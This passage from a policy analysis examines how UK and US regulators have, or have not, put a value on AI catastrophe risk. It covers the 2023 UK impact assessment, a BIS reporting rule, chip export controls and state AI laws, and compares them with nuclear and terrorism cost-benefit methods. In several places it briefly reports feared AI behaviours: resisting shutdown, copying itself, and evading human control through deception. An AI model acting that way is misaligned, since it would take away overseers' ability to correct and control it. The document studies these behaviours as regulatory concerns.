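| 7% (2003 text, higher rate) | $34 million |

The choice of rate matters much less if the catastrophe could come soon. For a loss five years away, the three rates give present values of $906 million, $863 million and $713 million. If an assessor expects the danger from AI to peak within a decade, revising the probability would therefore change the result far more than revising the discount rate.

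### Why a rule gets no credit for lowering the hazard

Officials set the discount rate centrally and apply the same rate to scenarios with and without the proposed rule. That makes sense for a flood barrier, which doesn't affect whether humanity survives, but it causes a problem for a rule meant to make survival more likely.

Suppose that L really were an extinction hazard of 1% a year, and that an AI rule lowered it to 0.9%. The expected value of the flood barrier's £1 billion benefit in year 100, discounting only for the hazard, would change as follows:

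**without the rule: £1 billion × exp(−1.0) = £368 million**

**with the rule: £1 billion × exp(−0.9) = £407 million**

The rule makes this one benefit worth £39 million more and also raises the value of every other future benefit that depends on society's survival. But an assessor who follows the standard method discounts at 1% with or without the rule, gets £368 million both times, and credits the rule with nothing. A higher official hazard would not help, because it would only reduce the value of the rule's other future benefits, such as preventing smaller accidents.

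An assessor can avoid this by counting the extra chance of survival as a benefit of the rule. Freeman and Groom point out that any adjustment to a discount rate has an equivalent adjustment to expected benefits. In the example, the assessor would leave the rate unchanged and enter the £39 million as a benefit. A real rule would require the baseline probability of extinction and the share of it that the rule removes, and neither can be obtained from L.

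If L already contains some AI extinction hazard, an assessor who adds that hazard to the benefit forecasts will reduce later benefits twice for the same risk. The assessor cannot correct for the overlap, because nobody has specified how much of L is existential risk. If L became purely a risk premium, as the review recommends, the overlap would disappear, but the assessor would have to get the whole extinction hazard from somewhere other than the discount rate.

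## What did the UK count when it assessed its AI rules?

In March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* compared the British government's options for regulating AI. It put a money value on only one benefit, the extra profit AI firms would make if the public trusted their products more. It also discussed the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, but without quantifying it, so it did not affect the totals.

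The assessment accompanied a white paper on AI regulation and opened a consultation, so it was an early version. The department planned to write a fuller one once it had better evidence and had settled the policy details.

### Four options over ten years

One option was to do nothing. Existing laws on data protection, equality and medical devices would continue to apply to AI, and the EU would adopt its AI Act, a law that puts special duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, as drafted in April 2021. Under option 1, the government would publish principles such as fairness and transparency, which existing regulators could apply voluntarily.

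Option 2, which the department preferred, would give those regulators a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. It would also set up central teams to monitor AI risks, look for new ones and coordinate the regulators. Businesses would have no new legal obligations. Option 3 would create a single AI regulator and copy the requirements of the draft EU Act, including bans on some systems and fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue.

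The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted costs and benefits over ten years and discounted them at 3.5% a year, the Green Book's standard rate at the time. It chose ten years because AI changes quickly and the period fitted Green Book guidance. Ten years is a sensible limit for forecasting how many firms will use AI, but it excludes any benefit a rule starting in 2023 would have from making a disaster in 2035 less likely.

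The baseline included growth forecasts for AI revenue, investment and adoption. Officials expected the risks to grow too, and assumed that regulators' extra spending to keep up with them would rise at half the AI sector's growth rate. The growing risks therefore raised the monetised cost of regulating, but the monetised benefits included nothing for preventing the harm.

### A price for trust

The table shows the results for the three active options in millions of pounds, and the department's rating of how much each would reduce AI risks and harms. Small differences in the sums come from rounding.

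| Option | Monetised costs | Monetised benefits | Net value | Reduction in AI risks and harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 | Low |
| 2. Duty on regulators, central teams | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 | Medium |
| 3. Central regulator, EU-style rules | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 | High |

The benefits column contains only the profit from greater demand for AI. Most of it comes from consumer spending, which officials estimated in several steps. Experts suggested that options 1 and 2 would raise public trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Two of the five sources of risk that consumers perceive seemed relevant to AI regulation, so officials counted 40% of the change. They then used a study of online shopping to convert lower perceived risk into a greater intention to buy, and applied the result to the AI sector's revenue and a 10% profit margin. For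 2023 this gave:

**0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million**

A second calculation, for the productivity gained when people share more data, added £0.1 million. The department gave its lowest confidence rating to both the change in trust and the online shopping figure.

In explaining this benefit, officials wrote that a serious accident would be more likely without good regulation, and that it could lead to boycotts and weaken demand for AI. This argument concerns the sales that firms would lose after an accident, but officials did not put a monetary value on any deaths.

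The cost estimates were also based on weak evidence. The department assumed that, under option 2, 80% of AI businesses and 10% of businesses that use AI would change what they do, and that each affected business would face 10% of the EU Act's compliance costs. It wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" beside each of these assumptions. It published the calculations anyway, to show how it planned to quantify the effects.

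Officials were therefore willing to use unsupported guesses for costs. This can reasonably be defended, because they started from an EU study that put compliance at about £37,000 for each high-risk system. If firms never spent more than that, the guess of 10% of the EU cost could be too low by a factor of ten at most, whereas a guess at the yearly chance of catastrophe could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

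The summary pages leave the low and high estimates of net value blank, but the department tested some assumptions later in the document. It varied the number of firms affected, the number of AI systems per firm, the share of systems classed as high-risk and the effect on trust.

| Option | Most favourable test | Least favourable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −£82 million | −£399 million |
| 2 | −£261 million | −£786 million |
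| 3 | −£4.4 billion | −£21.9 billion |

Every option loses money in every test. The department could not run the same kind of test on the amount of harm prevented, because its central estimate had no figure for it.

### How effects without a price decided the choice

On the monetary totals alone, doing nothing was the best option, since it costs nothing by definition. Option 1 also looked better than option 2, which had the same monetised benefit but cost about £184 million more. The department preferred option 2 because of effects it had not priced, such as clearer rules for business and a medium rather than low reduction in harm.

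The ratings rank the options but don't show how far apart they are. Officials expected option 2 to prevent more harm than option 1, but "medium" could mean twice as much or ten times as much, and a reader cannot compare that rating with £184 million.

The same problem affects the rejection of option 3, which the department rated highest for reducing harm. Its net cost was about £7.2 billion higher than option 2's. Officials also thought option 3 was inflexible and likely to deter innovation, so their choice doesn't show exactly how much they thought the extra safety was worth. But they did decide that a high rather than medium reduction in harm didn't justify those disadvantages. A break-even analysis would have shown how much extra harm option 3 had to prevent to cover its additional cost.

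Officials also rated each option red, amber or green against three objectives: economic growth, public trust and British leadership in AI. Reducing risk came under public trust. One proposed measure of success was the share of UK citizens who had experienced harm from AI, and how severe they felt that harm was. A survey of this kind could detect a rise in discrimination, but it would miss a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster unless the disaster had already happened.

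### Existential risk as a reason to act

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology discusses existential risk early in the assessment, where it explains why government needs to act. It treats the risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people who neither make nor use the product. Officials were thinking of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can solve problems in any field that requires human-level intelligence. They used a Cambridge research centre's definition of "existential", which covers human extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

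Officials described two ways a future AI system could cause a disaster. Someone could program it to do something devastating, or it could pursue a goal its makers thought beneficial in a destructive way, for example by using too many resources, damaging the environment or resisting being turned off. Officials noted that forecasts of when such systems would arrive varied widely, and that the systems could also greatly benefit future generations. They concluded that it was "prudent and sensible" to build up the capacity to regulate these risks.

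The passage doesn't give a probability. When officials estimated the benefits of reducing harm, they wrote mainly about consumers and used discrimination as their worked example. The paragraphs on existential risk don't affect any figure in the results table. The assessment therefore belongs in the second row of the earlier table of treatments, which covers assessments that describe the danger in words.

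Option 2 does fit the passage's conclusion, because the central teams would watch for new risks and advise when regulators needed more powers. Officials accepted that it might not deal with every risk, and that there would be a delay between a new danger appearing and Parliament legislating against it. They thought this acceptable because Parliament can legislate quickly and a rigid law might soon be out of date. They pointed out that the EU had drafted its Act before ChatGPT's release, and said the Act was not set up to deal with the issues such systems raise.

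This argument works well for harms that a country can notice and correct. If recruitment software discriminates against women, regulators can investigate, courts can award compensation and Parliament can change the law. The argument is weaker for a catastrophe, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Monitoring could still help if earlier signs appeared, such as a near miss or a dangerous ability discovered in testing. So the case for waiting depends partly on how likely such a warning is, which the department did not estimate either.

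### What the supporting study modelled

The government commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to model the effects of AI regulation. Its report, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), compares two options, a central AI regulator and changes to existing regulators' rules, with no new AI regulation. It models compliance costs, bans on AI systems, consumer trust, investment and the cost of running the regulators. It discusses trade and harm to consumers but does not quantify them.

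In the model, bans reduced AI revenue more than any other measure. The consultants also considered bans the main way to prevent harm, but could not calculate how much harm bans would prevent. A model that counts lost revenue but not prevented harm makes the most protective measure look like the most damaging one. The department's assessment has a similar gap. It assumed that option 3 would prohibit 3.2% of AI systems and counted £484 million in lost profit from bans and business closures, but included no monetised benefit from removing dangerous products.

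Frontier Economics identified five main kinds of harm: discrimination, manipulation of people's behaviour, harmful online content, unfair or unstable prices, and loss of privacy. The consultants thought existing regulators could deal better with prices and privacy, so they concentrated on the other three. They mentioned autonomous weapons but left them out because the subject was too sensitive. None of the three categories they concentrated on is about events that kill many people, although a catastrophe could begin with one of them.

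The consultants concluded that it "appears impossible" to put a money value on the harm that AI regulation would prevent. To give readers a sense of scale, they instead collected estimates of the total cost of some harms. One study estimated the cost of online harassment in Australia at about £2.1 billion, and another the worldwide cost of fake news at $78 billion. The consultants did not know how much of either cost AI caused or how much regulation could remove.

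For discrimination they went a step further. A 2018 study had estimated that workplace discrimination cost the UK economy £127 billion. The consultants asked what would follow if AI caused 1% of it and regulation prevented 10% of that part:

**£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million**

They rounded this to about £100 million. The department reprinted the example but did not add it to the benefits of any option. It could no longer access the 2018 study, so it did not know what period the £127 billion covered.

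The result depends heavily on whether the benefit recurs. If regulation prevented £100 million of discrimination every year for ten years, the benefit would be worth about £830 million at a 3.5% discount rate, more than twice the net cost of option 2. If it prevented £100 million only once, the benefit would cover less than a third of that cost. Both percentages were invented for illustration, so the example does not prove that option 2 was worth its cost, but it shows that counting one ordinary harm could have turned the net loss into a gain, even with catastrophe left out.

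This calculation has the same form as the benefit formula, but discrimination already happens, so researchers can estimate its total cost and then argue about percentages of it. Officials have no such total for an AI catastrophe.

### The evidence and the review

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave several reasons for having so few numbers. AI systems differ widely and change quickly, and officials had little data on their effects over time. No country had operated broad AI rules for long enough to evaluate them. Under the preferred option, existing regulators would decide how to apply the principles, and officials could only guess what they would do. The department concluded that it could not estimate the effects accurately at that stage. It cited Regulatory Policy Committee guidance that allows a qualitative analysis when evidence is limited and some policy decisions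 will come later.

All of these problems apply to ordinary harms too. The department might solve some of them by collecting data, and said it was already running an experiment on how recommendation algorithms affect online shoppers. That experiment can improve the estimate for misleading recommendations, but it would not help estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

The consultation was more likely to improve the cost figures than to produce evidence about catastrophe. Respondents could raise catastrophe when asked whether the case for acting covered "current and future harms", but the specific estimates on which the government requested evidence were the number of firms affected and what they would have to spend.

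The front page of the 2023 assessment has a reference number from the Regulatory Policy Committee, but the space for the committee's opinion is empty. Under the revised Better Regulation Framework, the committee now reviews proposals earlier in policymaking, according to the *RPC corporate report 2024 to 2025*. Because the committee rates the case for regulating, reviewers of a similar assessment could ask how existential risk affected the choice of options, even if the department had not quantified it.

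### A narrower rule for the most capable models

The government replied to the consultation in February 2024, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced existing models. It listed biosecurity and AI alignment, the problem of making systems follow human intentions, among the most pressing future risks.

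The UK also decided to wait before legislating. Ministers expected every country to need AI legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". They thought acting too early would lose some of AI's benefits and make it harder to adapt to new dangers.

The 2023 assessment is a poor guide to what the narrower rule would cost. Option 3 was expensive mainly because it covered so many businesses. It applied to all 3,269 AI firms and 40% of the roughly 432,000 firms that used AI, or about 173,000. Compliance made up £6.7 billion of its £7.6 billion cost. A rule for a few developers might cost each of them more, but the total would probably be far lower.

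The benefits would also differ. Requirements on the most capable models would do little about a small firm's biased recruitment software, and much of the case for them would rest on preventing severe harm. An assessor who used the 2023 method would therefore leave out most of the intended benefits.

### Why a risk register would not fill the gap

In its 2024 response, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it was recruiting a team to assess AI risks across the economy and would consult on a register of those risks. Officials often use registers to sort risks by likelihood and severity. The Government Office for Science was also preparing scenarios for AI in 2030. Work like this could help an assessor describe the danger better.

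Suppose an official register gave the invented disaster that kills one million people a 1% to 5% chance of happening within five years, or roughly 0.2% to 1% a year. That range might be precise enough for deciding whether to prepare hospitals and emergency services, because officials mainly need to know which dangers deserve attention first.

An assessor would still need to know how much of the risk a rule removed. If it removed 10%, the risk reduction could be as high as 1 in 1,000 a year. If it removed 0.1%, the reduction could be as low as 1 in 500,000 a year. The highest estimate is 500 times the lowest. A factor of five comes from the width of the register's band, and a factor of 100 comes from not knowing how well the rule works.

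The band would also cover disasters of only one severity, and the assessor would have to check whether it already accounted for developers' voluntary safety tests.

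## What have US authorities calculated for AI rules?

When the US Commerce Department proposed making developers report on their most advanced AI models, it estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year. It described the benefits in words and gave no probability of a catastrophe. Legislators in California and New York have specified how severe an AI catastrophe must be for their laws to apply, but not how likely one is.

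### A reporting rule with one cost figure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls and surveys of defence suppliers, published the proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden had told Commerce to collect the information. A company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or acquiring a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or if it planned to do either within six months. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in about twelve days.

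BIS would then send the company questions about the model, its security and its safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, or help terrorists or other non-state groups make biological weapons. Its definition of the models of concern also included those that could evade human control through deception. So the rule dealt directly with abilities that might lead to an AI catastrophe, but it only required companies to report the tests they had done, not to do any.

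The 5,000 hours were the total for all new respondents. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If there were 15, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or about 83 hours a quarter. BIS did not convert the hours into money, but at an assumed $200 an hour they would cost $1 million a year, a fiftieth of the cost of the invented AI testing rule.

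The range started at zero because the training threshold was higher than the computing power used to train all or virtually all existing models. BIS expected the number of companies to rise as the technology advanced, but noted that Commerce could limit the increase by updating the thresholds. It gave a single yearly figure for the paperwork and did not forecast how that figure would change.

The most detailed economic reasoning in the notice concerns small businesses. US law generally requires an agency to analyse how a rule would affect them, unless the agency certifies that the rule won't have a significant impact on a substantial number of them. Commerce certified this because only large technology companies could afford enough computing power for the rule to cover them.

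The rule might also have created a security risk, which can't be measured in hours. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. A single collection of facts about how each leading developer protects its models would be valuable to a thief, and a theft could make misuse more likely. In a full assessment, BIS would have had to subtract that risk from the rule's benefits.

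### Benefits described as national defence

BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about whether American industry can support national defence. It therefore explained the benefits mostly in terms of defence. The reports would help the government judge whether military suppliers could get the models they needed, and whether those models were reliable and secure against cyberattacks. They would also help the government prepare for adversaries who used AI to develop weapons.

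The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest to discussing casualties when it noted that accidents in defence work "could result in injury or even loss of life". Its announcement of the proposal called the information vital for ensuring that AI was safe and reliable and for limiting misuse by enemies. This treatment belongs in the "describe it in words" row of the earlier table. British officials discussed human extinction in their 2023 assessment, whereas BIS listed dangerous abilities without describing how large a disaster they might cause.

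The risk reduction would have been harder to estimate for this rule than for the invented testing rule. A report prevents a disaster only if the company has found the danger, officials recognise it in the report, the government acts in time and the action works. If each step has a 50% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the rule removes about 6% of the risk. If each has a 20% chance, it removes 0.16%.

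The government's later action would also cost money. If officials read a report and then spend $500 million on defences against a new biological threat, an assessor can't credit the reporting rule with the lives saved while counting only the 5,000 hours against it. The assessor would have to include the $500 million or credit the rule only with the value of learning about the danger earlier.

The baseline would also have had to include the mandatory survey that BIS had already sent in January 2024 to the companies it believed were developing such models. The proposed rule would have added regular updates and reached companies that BIS had not identified, so only the value of that extra information counts as a benefit.

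BIS's short treatment is still defensible. A rule that costs around $1 million a year does not need to achieve much to be worthwhile, and an agency could easily spend more on a careful study of catastrophe than companies would on complying. That argument would not work for a rule that required expensive tests or stopped companies from releasing their models.

### Which rules escape a full analysis

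Commerce classed the reporting rule as a "significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866. The order requires agencies to give OIRA some assessment of the costs and benefits of any significant rule. It requires a fuller analysis, with numbers where feasible, mainly for rules with a large effect on the economy. When BIS proposed the rule, the threshold was $200 million a year, and the paperwork cost was far below that.

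Both benefits and costs count towards the threshold, so whether the rule meets it could depend on the missing probability, as with Circular A-4's $1 billion threshold. The reporting rule's benefits would reach $200 million a year if it lowered the annual chance of the hypothetical million-death disaster by 1 in 50,000.

Executive Order 12866 also exempts rules that pertain to a "military or foreign affairs function of the United States". BIS did not claim this exemption for the reporting rule, even though it had justified the rule on defence grounds. The exemption does not cover rules on importing or exporting "non-defense articles and services". On that wording, a rule on exports of commercial AI chips would normally be subject to the order even if its purpose was national security.

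Two other exemptions are easy to confuse with this one. Congress freed most export-control rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before issuing a final rule. BIS can therefore put such a rule into force before outsiders have had a chance to dispute its reasoning, but OIRA can still review it. President Trump's Executive Order 14192, which also brought back the old Circular A-4, requires agencies to find ten rules to repeal for each new one, but exempts rules on military, national security and foreign affairs functions. That exemption doesn't excuse an agency from comparing costs and benefits under Executive Order 12866.

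Executive Order 12866 applies to agencies, so the president's own orders need no assessment. Biden's order had already set the reporting rule's initial thresholds and most of the information that companies would have to provide, so BIS did not control the main choices. BIS invited comments on how often companies should report and how it should store the data. It did not have to compare reporting with compulsory testing, which might have cost far more and prevented more harm.

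President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. The revocation did not require an assessment either.

### The restrictions on chip exports

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced AI chips and the unpublished weights of the most capable models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without training it.

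The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that hostile countries were using AI, some of it American, for purposes such as mass surveillance. It also warns of powerful cyberattacks and calls for "the world's AI" to run "on American rails". The administration presented the rule as protecting both security and the country's lead in AI, so a full assessment would have had to value several benefits besides a lower chance of catastrophe.

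The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) marked the rule as significant in the official record. In May 2025 the public docket had 67 comments and no supporting documents. Agencies often post a long regulatory impact analysis as a supporting document, so BIS does not seem to have posted one separately. BIS may still have done an analysis, since an agency can also print a shorter one in the rule itself.

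Paperwork would probably have been a small part of this rule's cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the rule imposed new global requirements on a fast-moving industry central to innovation. Chip companies could lose foreign sales, and customers abroad might pay more for computing power or wait longer for it. An assessor could begin to estimate these costs from sales records and prices.

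The safety benefit is harder to estimate, partly because export controls may only delay a danger. Suppose a group abroad would otherwise acquire a dangerous model in 2030, creating a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. If the controls delayed the acquisition until 2032, they would remove two years of risk. At $10 trillion per disaster, the expected benefit would be $2 billion before discounting. The benefit would be larger if governments used the two years to build defences, and smaller if the group bought chips from a supplier outside the United States. It could be negative if that supplier then grew and sold to less careful developers.

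Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and planned to rescind them. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, though people often describe it as rescinded. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had only begun the process. The text remains in the official code of regulations until Commerce completes it.

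GAO also decided that the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because Commerce had told its staff not to enforce any of the new requirements, which changed companies' obligations in practice. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before the rule takes effect. The agency must also send GAO any cost-benefit analysis it has done, but the act doesn't require it to do one.

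Removing a safety rule has costs and benefits, just as introducing one does. If the diffusion rule would have lowered the annual chance of the hypothetical disaster by one in a million, abandoning it had an expected cost of $10 million a year. Commerce argued that the rule would hold back American innovation, so an assessor would have to weigh this expected cost against the innovation and exports regained. An agency therefore needs the same missing probability estimate to remove such a rule as to introduce one.

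A new federal analysis could have appeared in 2026. BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to OIRA on 26 February, and OIRA announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier said it intended to replace parts of the diffusion rule with a more streamlined framework for using American AI technology securely abroad. The government's regulatory agenda listed the rule as "Other Significant", a category below the one for rules with the largest economic effects, so BIS might have published only a brief account of the costs and benefits even if it had gone ahead.

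### State laws that define the severity

Executive Order 12866 doesn't apply to state legislatures, and the analyses they usually receive are narrower. In California, the appropriations committees look at what a bill would cost state and local government. For an AI safety bill, that could include staff to receive developers' reports or lawyers to enforce the law. The cost to the state's budget would be the same whether the bill prevented a catastrophe or had no effect on safety, so this kind of fiscal analysis can't show whether the safety benefits justify the cost.

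Legislators have, however, been much more specific than BIS about what counts as a catastrophe.

| Measure | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | "mass casualties", with no number given | At least $500 million |
| California SB 53, signed in September 2025 | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" | More than $1 billion |
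| New York RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | "death or serious injury of one hundred or more people" | At least $1 billion |

Each measure also limits how the harm can come about. Under SB 53, for example, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of several things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The table shows the RAISE Act as it reached the governor, and legislators amended the act after she signed it.

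None of these definitions includes a probability. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident, but developers could disagree about what is material. One might count a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, while another might ignore anything below 1 in 100.

Legislators have a sensible reason to define catastrophe by severity alone. After a disaster, a court can count the dead and estimate the damage, but it can't easily check whether the chance of the disaster had been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Developers also don't need an official probability to know that they should test whether their models give useful advice on making weapons.

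An assessor needs a probability, and the laws help a little by describing the event clearly enough for experts to estimate one. That estimate would apply only to the event as the law defines it. An AI-assisted attack that injures 60 people would meet California's threshold, but it is far smaller than the threats that Phillips-Robins calls catastrophic. An assessor who multiplied experts' probability for the Californian definition by the loss from a million deaths would probably overestimate the benefit enormously.

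SB 53 may eventually produce better evidence. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But developers can assess this risk without quantifying it, and the law keeps the summaries out of the public record, so assessors in other states or the federal government might never see them.

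### Does the 2022 claim still hold?

In 2022, Phillips-Robins claimed that no public assessment had tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI, a claim that a single published example would disprove.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed its reporting rule partly to learn about models that could deceive people and escape their control. It estimated the cost of the paperwork but no other costs, and it did not estimate a benefit. In the UK's 2023 assessment, officials gave AI catastrophe as a reason to act but likewise put no value on preventing it.

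This is still a narrow test, because both documents come from national governments in only two countries, and a regulator elsewhere could have published a calculation. A classified or internal estimate would not contradict Phillips-Robins, who wrote only about public assessments. The state fiscal analyses would be counterexamples only if they also valued the harm that a law might prevent.

A break-even analysis would be a borderline case. If BIS had calculated that its rule needed to lower the yearly chance of the hypothetical disaster by only 1 in 10 million to cover $1 million in paperwork costs, it would have used the value of preventing the disaster without estimating the value of the rule itself.

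## How do regulators put numbers on rare disasters in other fields?

Regulators in other fields put numbers on disasters that have rarely or never happened. Nuclear regulators estimate how often a reactor's safety systems will fail together, and climate economists use models that a government has agreed to rely on. Security agencies calculate how far a rule would have to reduce the probability of an attack, without estimating that probability. When some people feared that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, physicists looked for natural events that would already have caused the same disaster. Only the security agencies' method works for AI without much new evidence.

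### Nuclear accidents

In a severe reactor accident, pressure can burst the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but the escaping gas carries radioactive material. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether 31 American reactors should have filters on their vents.

The NRC estimates the chance of an accident with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts break the accident down into a chain of failures, estimate the chance of each one and multiply. Suppose that a plant loses all its electrical power once in 1,000 years, that the emergency pump then fails 1 time in 10, and that operators then fail to connect a portable pump 1 time in 5. The yearly chance of a meltdown through this chain is:

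**1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/50,000**

A full assessment adds up many such chains. Pumps and generators fail often enough for engineers to keep records, so analysts can estimate the chance of a meltdown at a plant that has never had one. They must estimate the chance of each failure given that the earlier ones in the chain have already happened. An earthquake might cut the power and wreck the pump at the same time, so an analyst who treated the two failures as unrelated would greatly underestimate the chance of a meltdown.

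The three chances above are invented, but their product matches the figure that the NRC's *Evaluation of Options* uses for accidents in which a better vent would help. Staff based that figure on studies of individual plants, the agency's standard risk models and engineering judgement. It implies only about a 1.5% chance that any of the 31 reactors would have such an accident in their remaining 25 years, so the accident record could not have confirmed the figure.

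Staff then simulated what an accident would do. In one scenario, the containment bursts and people within 50 miles receive a combined radiation dose of 310,000 rem. Property damage outside the plant comes to $850 million. After weighting the various scenarios by their probability, staff expected a combined dose of 10.2 rem per reactor per year without new vents, and 2.0 rem with filtered ones. They valued each rem avoided at $2,000 and discounted 25 years of benefits at 3%:

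**(10.2 − 2.0) × $2,000 × (1 − exp(−0.03 × 25)) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $290,000**

The filter provides a benefit by reducing the harm a meltdown would cause, without making one less likely. The table shows the full result for one reactor, along with a test in which staff assumed that accidents were ten times more frequent.

| Filtered vent, per reactor | 1 accident in 50,000 years | 1 accident in 5,000 years |
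|---|---|---|
| Public health | $290,000 | $2.9 million |
| Workers' health | $19,000 | $190,000 |
| Property outside the plant | $600,000 | $6.0 million |
| Property at the plant | $430,000 | $4.3 million |
| Total benefit | $1.3 million | $13.4 million |
| Total cost | $16.1 million | $16.1 million |
| Net benefit | −$14.8 million | −$2.7 million |

The filter would cover its cost only if each reactor had an accident about once every 4,000 years. That result also depends on other assumptions. The NRC staff's presentation on the vents shows a gain of $353,000 per reactor at the higher accident rate, and its figures match a value of $4,000 per rem, which the agency was then considering. In a pessimistic simulation, an accident caused $33 billion of economic damage. Preventing that damage would be worth $11.6 million per reactor at the original accident rate, about 19 times the table's figure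 for avoided property damage outside the plant.

According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, filters for all the reactors would cost $520 million to $670 million. The best estimate of the benefits was $42 million to $87 million, and even the high estimate was only $230 million. Staff recommended the filters anyway, arguing that the numbers were very uncertain and that a filter would add a layer of protection and make emergency planning easier. Under the least favourable of the best estimates, these unquantified benefits had to be worth at least $630 million to justify the cost.

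The NRC's rules allow this kind of judgement. If the agency finds that a safety measure is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, it is not allowed to consider the cost. Staff did not make that finding for the filters, so they had to argue that the benefits justified the cost. The commissioners asked staff for a list of NRC decisions in which qualitative arguments had outweighed unfavourable numbers. In March 2013 they told staff to require stronger vents, without filters, and to study filtering further.

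NRC staff changed their minds about requiring filters after building a more detailed risk model. In *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction* (2015), they reported a lower accident rate and greater confidence in the numbers, and planned to drop the requirement. They also found that an individual's risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the agency's safety limit. Uncertainty about the risk had been one of their main reasons for wanting filters in 2012, so better data weakened that argument as well as lowering the estimated benefit.

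Other countries chose differently. According to the 2012 presentation, 38 of the 44 boiling-water reactors outside the United States already had filtered vents or commitments to install them. NRC staff explained in 2015 that regulators in most of these countries seemed to think it enough that filters would help in a severe accident, whereas the NRC also considered how unlikely such an accident was.

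The analysis in the 2015 paper leaves out sabotage and terrorism, as a footnote acknowledges. This is the weakest point for anyone hoping to copy the method. Pumps fail by accident, but a saboteur who knows that the main pump and its backup both matter can disable them together. Failure records are little help in estimating how often someone will try.

### Terrorist attacks

The Department of Homeland Security has this problem with most of its rules. When its agencies cannot state the probability of an attack, they use break-even analysis:

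**required risk reduction = yearly cost ÷ loss**

In 2020 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required some rail and bus operators to train staff to notice and respond to threats. TSA (2020) put the cost for 47 public transport and passenger rail operators at $2.44 million a year. Covering 253 operators would have cost $14.93 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the training could prevent an attack causing $1 billion of damage.

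| Version of the training rule | Yearly cost | Required fall in the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| 47 higher-risk operators | $2.44 million | 1 in 410 |
| Adding 206 more operators | $12.49 million extra | A further 1 in 80 |

To justify its cost, extending the rule to the extra operators would have to reduce risk about five times as much as covering the first 47, although TSA considered the extra operators less likely to suffer a serious attack. The agency rejected the extension because it doubted that the risk would fall in proportion to the cost. An official can make this comparison without knowing the chance of an attack on either group.

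The threshold depends on the loss the analyst chooses. If the attack caused $10 billion of damage, training the first 47 operators would need to lower its yearly chance by only 1 in 4,100. Agencies can deal with this by publishing several thresholds. For another proposed rule, TSA ran the calculation for four attack scenarios, according to a scorecard by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. TSA lacked data on the risk of an attack and on what people would pay to reduce it.

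The Mercatus scorecard gave that analysis four points out of five for its treatment of uncertainty, but none for empirical evidence that the rule would work. TSA had described earlier aircraft rules without showing that they had succeeded. Both scores seem fair to me, because a break-even analysis can be clear about its uncertainties without showing whether the rule reaches the threshold.

Treating scenarios separately can also make a rule look worse than it is. Analysts calculate each threshold as if the rule's only benefit were preventing that one kind of attack, even though the same training might help against bombs, hijackings and vehicle attacks. They could correct for this by adding up the expected losses avoided in all the scenarios, but they would then need a probability for each.

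RAND, a research organisation, developed a version that uses a probability model. It applied the method to a proposed rule on the documents that travellers need at US land borders, because existing data and methods could not support an ordinary estimate of the benefits. The model estimates the yearly loss from terrorism, and the analyst then calculates what share of that loss the rule must prevent to justify its cost. If the estimated loss were $1 billion a year and the rule cost $50 million a year, the rule would have to prevent 5% of the loss. Officials may find a percentage easier to judge than a change in a tiny probability, but this version requires an estimate of the probability of an attack, which the simpler formula does not.

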